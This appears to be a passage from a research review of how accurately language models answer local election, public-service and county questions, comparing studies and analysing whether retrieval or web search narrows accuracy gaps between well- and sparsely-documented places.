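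The testers judged just over half of all the answers inaccurate and 40 per cent harmful, according to The Daily Beast's *Study Finds AI Models Gave False, Harmful Answers About Elections*. Those totals can be used to compare models but not states, and developers have long since replaced all five models.

Models may also answer local questions with national information. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *The 2026 Midterms* that generative AI tends to skew its answers about elections to the national level. A voter who asks how a county handles postal ballots could get a correct account of federal law that leaves out the county's own steps.

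Models can give outdated rules even when they can search the web. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in English and Spanish in June 2026, with search switched on. In Minnesota, the witness to an absentee ballot used to have to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but since 2024 any adult US citizen can be a witness. When the researchers asked which documents an absentee voter needs, 7 of the 12 answers were outdated or wrong, often because they gave the old witness rule.

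A court ruled in 2025 that Pennsylvania election offices cannot reject a postal ballot only because the voter left the date off the envelope or wrote the wrong one. Every model got this wrong in at least one of the two languages. Official guidance and news reports gave the old rule for years, so probably far more text still supports the old rule than the new one.

Models may also leave out exceptions to a procedure, even when they can describe them if asked directly. Utah requires voters to write four digits of an identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can still accept a ballot without them by checking the signature. When researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. But a voter who has never heard of the rule is unlikely to ask about it directly. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned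 the digits and only 4 explained the signature check.

### Public services in the UK

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit research organisation, led the largest of these tests on public services. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website. They had a language model write questions an ordinary person might ask about each page, with reference answers, and based the style of the questions on real posts from online forums. This produced 22,066 questions on subjects such as benefits, tax, childcare and immigration.

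The researchers tested 11 models without web search. Seven answered 7,355 of the questions, and the other four, all from OpenAI, answered 500. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked each one against the reference answer.

The score combines precision, the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference (with a maximum of 1):

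score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference contains eight facts and a model makes twelve claims, six of them supported, precision is 50 per cent, recall is 75 per cent and the score is 60 out of 100. The table gives the results, including how many more claims the average answer contained than the reference.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Extra claims per answer | Abstained, per cent |
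|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 87.3 | 92.3 | 16.6 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.7 | 92.3 | 6.7 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 92.3 | 8.4 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 89.7 | 5.4 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0 | 95.6 | 14.2 | 0.20 |
| o3 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 14.0 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 93.3 | 11.8 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.7 | 93.8 | 7.5 | 0.60 |
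| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 92.7 | 8.5 | 0.40 |
| Kimi-K2 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 5.7 | 1.37 |

Every model's median score is well above its average, so most answers were good and a minority were very bad. GPT-5.2 had a median of 95.6 but an average of only 81, so it must have scored very low on some questions. Users have no easy way to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

Models almost never abstained. The highest rate was 1.37 per cent, and the program that detected abstentions wrongly flagged about 0.67 per cent of ordinary answers, so most of the rates in the table may really be zero. Answers that gave a warning or suggested consulting an expert did not count as abstentions, so some answers may have included useful cautions.

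The scores are probably too high. A reference answer is about 500 characters long, and a claim that goes beyond it should lower precision. Claude 4.5 Haiku added about 17 claims to each answer but still had the highest average. The judging model may have accepted claims that the reference does not support, or given credit for the same fact several times. It was also one of the 11 models tested, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

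Some of the errors could have been costly. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly listed a court order as a requirement for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Anyone who followed this advice would have gone to unnecessary trouble and expense. GPT-OSS-20B gave the wrong rules for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Its answer limited the benefit to guardians of a child who had died and excluded anyone receiving other benefits for the child.

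The test cannot show whether accuracy varies by place. Majithia and colleagues assigned each imaginary user to England, Wales, Scotland or Northern Ireland, but they compared scores between models, not between nations. All the questions come from one well-organised national website. Models are likely to do worse on council rules for parking permits, bin collections and housing lists, because each set of rules applies to one area and appears on few sites other than the council's own.

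### Error rates in election tests

In tests of election information in 2025 and 2026, the share of answers with factual errors ranged from zero to more than a third. The British think tank Demos found one of the highest rates, 34.1 per cent, when it tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the 2026 Scottish election. The chatbots gave the wrong election date, invented a candidate and made up an expenses scandal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services*.

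The chatbots also gave wrong information about whether voters needed identification. The rules are easy to confuse because voters must show photo ID at UK general elections, which is the better-known rule, but not at Scottish Parliament elections.

Demos asked about three real constituencies, but the reported error rates are broken down by chatbot, not by place. In *A Scottish Post*, Robinson reports that they range from 9 per cent for Grok to 56 per cent for Replika, with ChatGPT at 46 per cent. The average of 34.1 per cent depends heavily on which services Demos chose, since people do not usually ask a companion chatbot like Replika about voting rules. The whole test also took place on a single day.

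The company Forum AI found a similar rate in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and that nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The article also says that 90 per cent of these answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", a broader measure under which an answer could fail by citing a poor source for a correct fact. The 36 per cent figure combines all the election questions, so it can't be used to compare states.

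*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The study covers seven AI services and 63 closely contested US races, with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October 2026 sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or go on the wrong day.

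Gardner found that about a third of Claude's answers about voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Gardner gives no error rates by place, and closely contested races are among the best-documented elections in the country because they attract so much coverage.

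At the other extreme, States United found no factual errors when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries in early 2026 on questions about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. A few months earlier, in different states, the error rates had been 8.2 per cent for ChatGPT and 6.9 per cent for Google. However, most of the questions were basic, such as how to register and when the general election is. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked about exceptions and recent changes to the law, and 12 per cent of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16 per cent were correct but left out something important.

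The error rates therefore vary widely in large part because the organisations asked different questions and tested different chatbots. None of these averages can serve as an estimate of how often a model is wrong about a small county's procedures.

### Differences between states and counties

De la Fuente and colleagues compare only ten states. Answers about Georgia had the lowest rate of outdated or inaccurate information, at 7 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for Pennsylvania and 28 per cent for Ohio. The average across all ten states was about 15 per cent for English and Spanish answers combined, and the state figures appear to combine the two languages as well.

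Ohio scored 21 points lower than Georgia. The researchers point to complicated rules with many conditions and recent changes, which Ohio shares with the other two low-scoring states, Arizona and North Carolina. Sparse documentation is an unlikely reason for the gap, because Georgia and Ohio have about 11 and 12 million people and both get a lot of election coverage.

The choice of questions may also explain part of the gap. Eight of the 15 questions for each state concerned that state's own laws or recent changes, so some states probably got harder questions than others. Comparing only the seven questions that every state shared would be fairer. The researchers also picked states where they expected problems and asked each question only once. They describe the differences as "indicative rather than exact".

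The results for individual models suggest that errors will be easier to fix in some states than in others. In Ohio, the share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 30 per cent for the worst model to 83 per cent for the best, so the information was available and a better model could use it. In Arizona, no model got above 70 per cent, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart.

De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that up-to-date information about Arizona was hard for any model to find, giving the deadline for correcting a mismatched signature as an example. But the signature question accounts for only two of each model's 30 answers, so there must have been other difficulties too.

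Language made about as much difference as the state did. In English, 71 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55 per cent in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out more details. In Minnesota, the figures were 77 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Spanish. Residents of a county with many Spanish speakers could therefore get worse answers on average, even if its election office publishes excellent information in English.

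States United also found that the completeness of lists of candidates for governor varied by state. All the lists for Arizona left out at least one declared candidate, compared with 77.8 per cent of those for Michigan and 44.4 per cent of those for Pennsylvania. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only nine answers per state. Arizona's lists were harder to complete because it had at least nine candidates at the time and more were still entering. As with restaurants, a high omission rate may reflect how many names there are to list rather than how little the model knows about the place.

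Only one of these tests covers the whole country. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for guides to the races and candidates at an address in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district 48 per cent of the time.

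The newspaper analysed just over 3,000 guides, or about one per county, so each chatbot probably covered only a sixth of the counties. That would still be enough to compare rural and urban places, but Schaul and Duncan's main figures are national.

A rural-urban comparison that asked chatbots which congressional district an address is in would also favour rural counties. Most rural counties lie within a single district, and Wyoming has only one, so the county's name is usually enough to find the answer. Los Angeles County contains parts of many districts, so the chatbot has to work out which one includes the address. A fairer comparison would use a question that is similarly difficult everywhere, such as where the county election office is.

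### Beyond elections

Language models probably answer questions about elections more accurately than questions about other local procedures. De la Fuente and colleagues note that elections attract more official guidance, voter guides and news coverage than other civic procedures, and caution that their results may not apply to less visible ones. A county's rules for burning brush or getting a fee waived at the health clinic may appear on one web page, or only on a notice at the counter. *CIVI*, which tests questions about different levels of government, found lower average accuracy on municipal questions than on federal ones, which is consistent with models doing worse on less documented subjects.

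Democracy Works' *AI and Our Elections Trust Problem* (2026) argues that risks grow where election offices don't post good information in a form that software can read, because AI systems then invent answers. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it, and Democracy Works has an interest in the matter because it supplies election information to AI companies. Researchers could test the claim by asking the same questions about counties with good and bad official websites and comparing the error rates.

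### What a wrong answer can cost

These studies tested chatbots and did not follow people who acted on the answers, so they can show what harm an error could cause but not how often such harm has occurred.

Under a temporary Arizona law, voters in 2026 had five calendar days after election day to confirm a signature that officials could not match. Five of the six models gave the older limit of five business days in at least one answer. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who relied on the old rule could have waited until Tuesday 10 November, two days after the actual deadline of Sunday 8 November.

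Distance can make an error more harmful. Models often gave wrong instructions about which polling place an Ohio voter should use after missing the deadline to report a change of address. A city voter sent to the wrong polling place may be only a few streets from the right one, but a voter in a remote county may be unable to reach it before the polls close. Several answers also suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot. Someone who lives far from the nearest drop-off point might well ask a neighbour to do this, and in some states the neighbour could face criminal penalties.

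Bot Mutiny reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Someone who missed the real deadline could still vote, because Michigan allows in-person registration through election day. But they would have to register at the local clerk's office, which is harder for people without a car or in small townships where the office has short hours.

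Chatbots were more cautious about where polling places are. When States United asked for the closest polling place in a state without giving an address, ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 88.2 per cent of its answers, compared with 33.6 per cent for other questions. Google's written summaries mentioned it every time. If the website is up to date, such a referral is much safer than a guess for someone with only one polling place within reach.

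## Does the gap close when the model is given the right document?

A referral to an official website leaves the user to look up the answer. With retrieval, the system finds the page and the model answers from it. The search and the reading can each work less well for some places than for others. Accuracy for a group of places is then:

accuracy = P(found) × accuracy with the page + P(not found) × accuracy without it

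P(found) is the share of questions for which the system finds the right page. Suppose a model's closed-book accuracy is 70 per cent for a city and 40 per cent for a rural county. The system finds the right page for 90 per cent of the city questions but only 50 per cent of the county questions. Given the right page, the model answers 95 per cent correctly for both places. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5 per cent for the city and 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 40 = 67.5 per cent for the county. The table adds two variations.

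| Situation | City, per cent | Rural county, per cent | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Retrieval, failed searches do no harm | 92.5 | 67.5 | 25 |
| Retrieval, failed county searches return a page about a same-named place | 92.5 | 57.5 | 35 |
| Retrieval, right page found 90 per cent of the time for both | 92.5 | 89.5 | 3 |

In the third row, when the search fails, the model gets the wrong page and its accuracy on the county falls from 40 to 20 per cent. This makes the gap wider than it is without retrieval, although answers about the county are still more accurate on average. In the second row, the gap shrinks by 5 points, but the county's error rate goes from twice the city's to more than four times the city's.

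With these figures, retrieval narrows the gap only if the system finds the right page for more than about 41 per cent of the county questions, or 57 per cent if failed searches make the model's answers worse. The example probably overstates accuracy on the county questions, because it assumes that the model can answer 40 per cent of those for which the search failed. A fact that is hard to find online is likely to be missing from the training data too.

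### Finding the page

Older search systems match the words in a question to those in each document. Many newer ones convert questions and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds on the trivia questions that Mallen and colleagues had generated from Wikidata. They counted a search as successful if at least one of the top ten Wikipedia passages contained the answer. They then had GPT-3.5 answer the questions from the passages.

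| Search method | Found, rare subjects, per cent | Found, well-known subjects, per cent | Correct, rare subjects, per cent | Correct, well-known subjects, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | – | – | 22.7 | 50.3 |
| Keywords (BM25) | 62.6 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 42.6 |
| Embeddings (Contriever) | 52.3 | 80.0 | 29.7 | 52.7 |
| Embeddings trained on rare subjects (RPDR) | 74.5 | 81.3 | 41.4 | 52.1 |

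The ordinary embedding system found answers about well-known subjects much more often, and the gap in correct answers fell only from 28 points to 23. Keyword search reduced it to 12, but half of that reduction came from GPT-3.5 doing worse on well-known subjects. Training the search system on rare subjects cut the gap to 11 points without this loss. GPT-3.5 is an old model and few of the questions resemble a request for clinic hours, but the search problem isn't confined to old systems. NV-Embed, a stronger embedding system, found answers for 89.9 per cent of questions about well-known subjects and 55.0 per cent of those about rare ones.

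Embeddings can fail to distinguish names that rarely appear in the search system's training data. For a question about where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever ranked a page about John X of Antioch first. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) likewise concludes that retrieval cannot close the gap for rare subjects until search systems get better at finding them. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) reports that search systems also tend to rank passages with common, well-known answers above passages with rare or recent ones. A page with ordinary weekday hours might therefore rank above the page for a clinic that opens twice a week, although the paper did not test this.

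Place names are especially hard to match to the right place. In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) gave five embedding models a place name with some surrounding text and had them pick the place from a list of 51,249. One set of names came from local newspaper articles full of places that share a name. On this set, the best model's first choice was in the right country 53 per cent of the time, and no model placed more than 49 per cent of the names within 161 kilometres of the right spot.

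Forcing the search to choose a country first, then a province, then a locality raised the best country score to 87 per cent, but it didn't improve the best score for the exact location. Errors clustered in parts of the United States, where many places share a name. The embedding models were small, and none of them had the other signals a commercial search engine uses, such as the user's location.

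A search can miss the relevant statute even when it is confined to the right jurisdiction. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, collected 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in more than 50 US states and territories. When systems searched only the right jurisdiction's statutes, keyword search returned a relevant statute in its top ten results for 41 per cent of questions, and a widely used embedding model did so for 51 per cent. The questions and the statutes often had few words in common.

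Giving GPT-4o-mini retrieved statutes raised its accuracy from about 48 per cent, no better than chance, to 72 per cent. Zheng and colleagues do not compare well-documented and sparsely documented jurisdictions, so the result shows how often searches fail but not whether they fail more often for sparsely documented places.

### Using the right page

If the search always succeeded, any remaining gap would come from how well the model uses the page. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, tested this with companies instead of places. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the headquarters, founding year, industry and leaders of 2,135 companies from 15 national stock indices, including those of the United States, Japan, Ghana and Chile. Half the questions named the company and asked for the fact, and the other half gave the fact and asked which of four companies it described.

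Six models answered questions about companies under four conditions: with no supporting text, with the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article, with a misleading paragraph, and with an irrelevant one. For the Wikipedia condition, the researchers removed questions about headquarters, founding years and leaders if the paragraph did not mention the answer.

They then grouped the markets by how accurately each model answered without the paragraph. The table compares the least and most accurate groups that have reported results. These groups can contain different markets for different models. In each cell, the first figure is the accuracy without the paragraph, given as the midpoint of the group's range, and the second is the accuracy with it.

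| Model | Fact | Weakest markets, per cent | Strongest markets, per cent | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Founding year | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 7 → 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | Founding year | 79 → 84 | 99 → 100 | 20 → 16 |
| GPT-5 nano | Founding year | 54 → 58 | 95 → 96 | 41 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Founding year | 22 → 21 | 76 → 85 | 54 → 64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Founding year | 56 → 62 | 88 → 91 | 32 → 29 |
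| Llama-3.1-8B | Founding year | 19 → 25 | 35 → 36 | 16 → 11 |
| GPT-5 | Headquarters | 80 → 88 | 99 → 99 | 19 → 11 |
| GPT-5 mini | Headquarters | 76 → 75 | 99 → 98 | 23 → 23 |
| GPT-5 nano | Headquarters | 64 → 74 | 98 → 97 | 34 → 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Headquarters | 52 → 62 | 98 → 98 | 46 → 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Headquarters | 38 → 40 | 94 → 93 | 56 → 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Headquarters | 28 → 30 | 76 → 77 | 48 → 47 |

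The gap shrank in ten of the twelve comparisons but remained above 20 points in eight. GPT-5 came closest to closing it. Havaldar and Santus argue that retrieval helps most where a model is already most accurate without it. These figures don't support this claim very well, because the weakest markets usually gained more than the strongest, which had little room to improve.

The results for questions about company leaders fit the researchers' argument better. GPT-5 nano's gap grew from 30 points to 66, and the gaps for Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-70B also widened. But these results exclude the 86 per cent of leader questions for which the paragraph did not name the person. The paragraph made almost no difference to any model on questions about industry, and the researchers did not check whether it contained the answer.

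Some of the scores are so low that the test may be faulty. The founding year was in the paragraph, yet Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 21 per cent of the time in its weakest markets, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Llama-3.1-8B did not exceed 40 per cent in any group. Even a small model can normally copy a year from a short paragraph easily. Havaldar and Santus also could not explain why GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-5 mini at picking the company that matched a fact.

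Several of the smaller markets contribute very few companies. The Chilean index has 23 companies and the Mexican one has 30. After the exclusions, only about five Chilean and six Mexican companies were left for the founding-year questions, and no Ghanaian company was left for the questions about leaders. Because of the exclusions, the scores with the paragraph also cover fewer questions than the closed-book scores, so part of each change may come from the different mix of questions.

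The excluded questions show that a system can find the right page and still not find the answer, which the formula does not capture. The opening paragraph did not mention the headquarters city for 73 per cent of the Ghanaian companies, compared with 19 per cent of the American ones. Founding years were missing less often for the Ghanaian companies (39 per cent) than for the American ones (59 per cent), and the missing facts may have been further down the article. Still, a county health department's website may be easy to find but not list a clinic's hours.

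Companies are also an imperfect substitute for places. Every company in the test is publicly listed and nearly all have a Wikipedia summary, so even the least known is probably better documented than a rural clinic. Answers about larger companies were more accurate, but accuracy still differed between markets after the researchers allowed for revenue. The result is evidence that giving a model the right document may not equalise accuracy, but it can't show how large the remaining gap would be between a city and a remote county.

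Newer models seem to use documents better. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests models on long documents and compares their scores when they receive only the right pages with their scores when a search system chooses the pages. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when the search found every page needed, but 35 to 39 points when it missed one. Their accuracy therefore depends far more on whether the search finds the right pages than on how well they read them, as in the example of the city and the county.

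This was not true of every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 26 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 20 even when they had all the right pages, usually because they cited the correct page but took the wrong value from it. A page that lists the hours of several clinics would give a model many chances to make this mistake.

### When the search returns the wrong page

The misleading paragraphs in the company study resemble pages about same-named places. In the paper's example, the researchers took a paragraph about Johnson & Johnson and changed the name to Apple, so that Apple appeared to be a drug company based in New Brunswick, New Jersey. (Elsewhere the paper says they instead changed only the relevant fact in the correct paragraph.) A page about a Washington County in another state likewise gives accurate information about the wrong place under the right name.

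GPT-5 lost between 27 and 62 per cent of the headquarters answers it had got right without any text, depending on the group of markets. The drop from 40 to 20 per cent in the county example, a loss of half the correct answers, falls within this range. When the irrelevant paragraph kept the other company's real name, GPT-5 lost at most 6 per cent of its correct headquarters answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost 27 to 69 per cent. A strong model may therefore ignore a page about a neighbouring county but answer from one about a distant county with the same name.

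Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found an even larger effect in two open models. They asked the same questions with the relevant facts correct, missing or wrong. On questions the models could answer without help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered only 8 per cent correctly when given wrong facts, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12 per cent. Llama mostly abstained, and gave a wrong answer about 20 per cent of the time. This is a harsher test than most real searches, because the researchers deliberately replaced the right answer with a false one.

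The evidence is mixed on whether wrong pages do more damage when the subject is obscure. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports that supplied text sways models more easily when the subject is unfamiliar. That would make a wrong page more harmful for a sparsely documented place, and a right page more useful. The company study shows no consistent pattern. Misleading paragraphs overturned 27 per cent of GPT-5's correct headquarters answers in its weakest markets and 58 per cent in its strongest. For GPT-5 nano's correct answers about founding years, the figures were 62 per cent in its weakest markets and 31 per cent in its strongest.

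A search can also return the right page together with a wrong one. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) gave models documents about different subjects that share a name, and the models often merged the facts. Someone asking about a clinic in one Washington County could get its real address with the opening hours of a clinic in another.

A model can answer correctly from a page about the wrong place. *GeoRisk-RAG* (Ravi, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval on 449 questions about wildfires in the United States. With ordinary retrieval, 68.3 per cent of answers were right when the passages fitted the place in the question and 68.6 per cent when they concerned a different place. Much wildfire advice is the same everywhere, and half the questions did not depend on location. The paper does not give the number of cases in each category, but another method scored 100 per cent with passages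 about the wrong place, so there may have been very few such cases.

When rules differ between towns, a document about the wrong town can lead the model to a wrong answer. Ravi and colleagues note that Ashland, Oregon, bans planting highly flammable trees and shrubs within 30 feet of a building, while Bend, also in Oregon, has no such rule. With ordinary retrieval, the model confidently answered about 9 per cent of location-dependent questions from irrelevant passages.

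### Choosing from a list of real restaurants

In a second part of their restaurant study, Chen and colleagues removed the search step. For each neighbourhood, they gave the models the names and addresses of 100 real restaurants, drawn at random from those within 5 kilometres. The models had to choose exactly ten from the list for each imaginary user.

The average fabrication rate fell from 31.1 per cent to 0.0 per cent, so the differences between neighbourhoods in invented names practically disappeared. This is the clearest case of a gap closing when models have the right information. The task was also easy, because the models only had to copy names. The test doesn't show whether they would have given the restaurants' opening hours correctly.

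However, even after answering for all 320 user profiles, a model had on average never chosen 41.5 per cent of the listed restaurants. Picking ten at random for each profile would have left out almost none of them, while giving every profile the same ten would have left out 90 per cent.

The models also tended to pass over the same restaurants. All five ignored 18.8 per cent of them, compared with the 2.0 per cent Chen and colleagues would expect if the models chose independently. Restaurants with more Yelp reviews were much more likely to be chosen, while their average rating made little difference. Since the list contained only names and addresses, the models were probably relying on what they had learned in training. The amount written about a restaurant can therefore affect whether a model recommends it, even when the model is given its name and address.

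Leaving a restaurant out of a recommendation is not a factual error. The user asked for ten restaurants and got ten real ones, and there is no single correct set of ten. An omission would be an error only if the user had asked for a complete list. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish "epistemic" failures, which come from missing knowledge, from "allocative" ones, which concern how a model distributes attention. A restaurant can lose customers because of an allocative failure even if the model tells the user nothing false.

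## Does live web search narrow the gap or widen it?

With live search, a chatbot has to find the right page itself, so the gap narrows only if its searches work almost as well for sparsely documented places as for others. Two studies have compared accuracy across parts of the world with and without search, and in most of their comparisons the gap was wider with it. Search made the models less accurate overall in the older study but much more accurate in the newer one, where the regions that fell behind still got better answers than before. Neither study compares rural places with cities.

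### Accuracy with and without search

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 600 claims from the news, 100 from each of six world regions. Half were false and came from fact-checks by the news agency AFP. The rest were true and came from leading outlets in each region. The models labeled each claim true, false or unclear under three conditions: from memory, with a Wikipedia lookup tool, and with the article the claim came from. The study grouped North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South.

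| Model | Condition | Global North, per cent correct | Global South, per cent correct | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | From memory | 74.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia tool | 42.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o | Right article | 99.7 | 97.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From memory | 92.0 | 77.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia tool | 63.0 | 34.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Right article | 99.0 | 98.3 | 0.7 |
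| Llama 3.3 | From memory | 89.0 | 75.3 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Wikipedia tool | 88.3 | 72.0 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | Right article | 99.7 | 98.3 | 1.4 |

The gap almost disappeared when models had the right article. The task was easy, because an AFP fact-check includes the verdict, and the true claims were usually in the headline or first lines of their articles.

The Wikipedia tool made all three models less accurate. Claude's accuracy fell by 42 points on African claims and 23 on North American ones, and its gap doubled. Llama's gap grew by about 3 points. GPT-4o's gap hardly changed, mainly because its accuracy fell by 43 points on European claims, compared with 24 on African ones.

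The paper also reports that accuracy was 29.5 per cent higher on average for the Global North. That figure appears to be an average of the relative differences in the nine comparisons. The average gap is about 13 percentage points.

Much of the lost accuracy came from "unclear" verdicts, which the researchers counted as errors. The table shows how many of the 600 verdicts were wrong or unclear.

| Model | Wrong, from memory | Wrong, with Wikipedia | Unclear, from memory | Unclear, with Wikipedia |
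|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7 | 184 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42 | 24 | 49 | 285 |
| Llama 3.3 | 100 | 95 | 7 | 24 |

All three models gave fewer wrong verdicts with Wikipedia than without it. When Claude chose true or false, it was right 92 per cent of the time in both conditions.

Coelho and colleagues do not break down unclear verdicts by region, but the totals show that these verdicts make up most of the gap between the Global North and Global South for two of the models. GPT-4o gave only seven wrong verdicts with Wikipedia, so unclear ones must account for at least 16 points of its 19-point gap. For Claude, they must account for at least 21 of 29 points. People using these two models to check claims from the Global South would have got many more unclear verdicts than people checking claims from the Global North, but few extra wrong ones. Llama seldom gave unclear verdicts,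 and wrong ones make up at least half of its gap.

Wikipedia is also an odd place to check a rumour. In one example, GPT-4o had to judge whether Vladimir Putin had made some remarks about "rich Africans". It requested two sections of Putin's Wikipedia article that did not exist, then read one on his public image and answered "false". The answer was correct, but the article was unlikely to mention an invented quotation, whereas a search of the whole web might have found the AFP fact-check. The models also date from 2024, so the study is better evidence about narrow search tools than about current assistants.

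Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested the kind of search people now use. Each day for 14 days in February 2026, they asked six models about that day's BBC News articles, with each developer's own search tool switched on. The 2,100 multiple-choice questions came from six BBC services, in English (for the United States and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each question was about a detail, such as when and where on a road in Kanpur a Lamborghini had crashed. All six models did worst in Hindi, where they averaged 79.3 per cent, compared with averages of 88.9 to 91.3 per cent for the other services.

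The researchers also ran the questions with search switched off. Accuracy on the US and Canadian questions was 31 to 46 points lower, so search mattered a lot for news this recent. It helped least in Hindi. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy by about 31 points on the US and Canadian questions, to 88.6 per cent, but by only about 15 points on the Hindi ones, to 75.4 per cent. Without search, GPT-5 had been about 3 points more accurate on the Hindi questions, so search created a 13-point gap in favour of the US and Canadian questions even though it improved accuracy on both sets.

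The scores without search are a poor measure of what GPT-5 knew about each region, because the events happened after its training and a model can often eliminate some of five options by common sense. Multiple choice also inflates the scores of models that search. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 per cent.

The Hindi result may have causes other than thin documentation. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these topics in every region. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't remove it. The researchers also sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have steered the Hindi searches towards English pages. India as a whole is not sparsely documented, although many of the villages in these stories probably are.

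### Counties and neighbourhoods in the United States

There is less evidence from within a single country. Gao and colleagues ran two of their models with web search on *LocalBench*'s questions about US counties.

| Model | Search | Non-numerical questions, per cent correct | Non-numerical questions, per cent answered | Numerical questions, per cent correct | Numerical questions, per cent answered |
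|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 47.0 | 100.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 35.6 | 92.9 | 15.5 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 52.5 | 100.0 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 56.8 | 91.7 | 12.8 | 100.0 |

On the non-numerical questions, search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a little, by 4.3 points, and made GPT-4.1 much worse. The paper's abstract gives Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, but this matches a comparison between Pro with search and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. On numerical questions, Pro's score did not change with search. The paper reports a gain of 5.3 points, which again matches a comparison with Flash.

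Both models left more of the non-numerical questions unanswered when they could search. If the score counts unanswered questions as wrong, Gemini's false answers fell from about 48 per cent of the questions without search to 35 per cent with it, a bigger improvement than the accuracy figures show. GPT-4.1's false answers rose from 53 to 57 per cent, even though it answered fewer questions.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the two models differ in how well they filter out poor search results. The limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response may also have played a part. Answers based on a search tend to be longer, so the limit may have cut some off before they answered the question. GPT-4.1 did get better at numerical questions, perhaps because search engines can find official statistics in public tables.

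The paper doesn't separate rural and urban counties in its closed-book scores or its scores with web search. If half the questions were about urban counties, Gemini's average gain of 4 points could mean a gain of 8 points for urban counties and none for rural ones, or the reverse.

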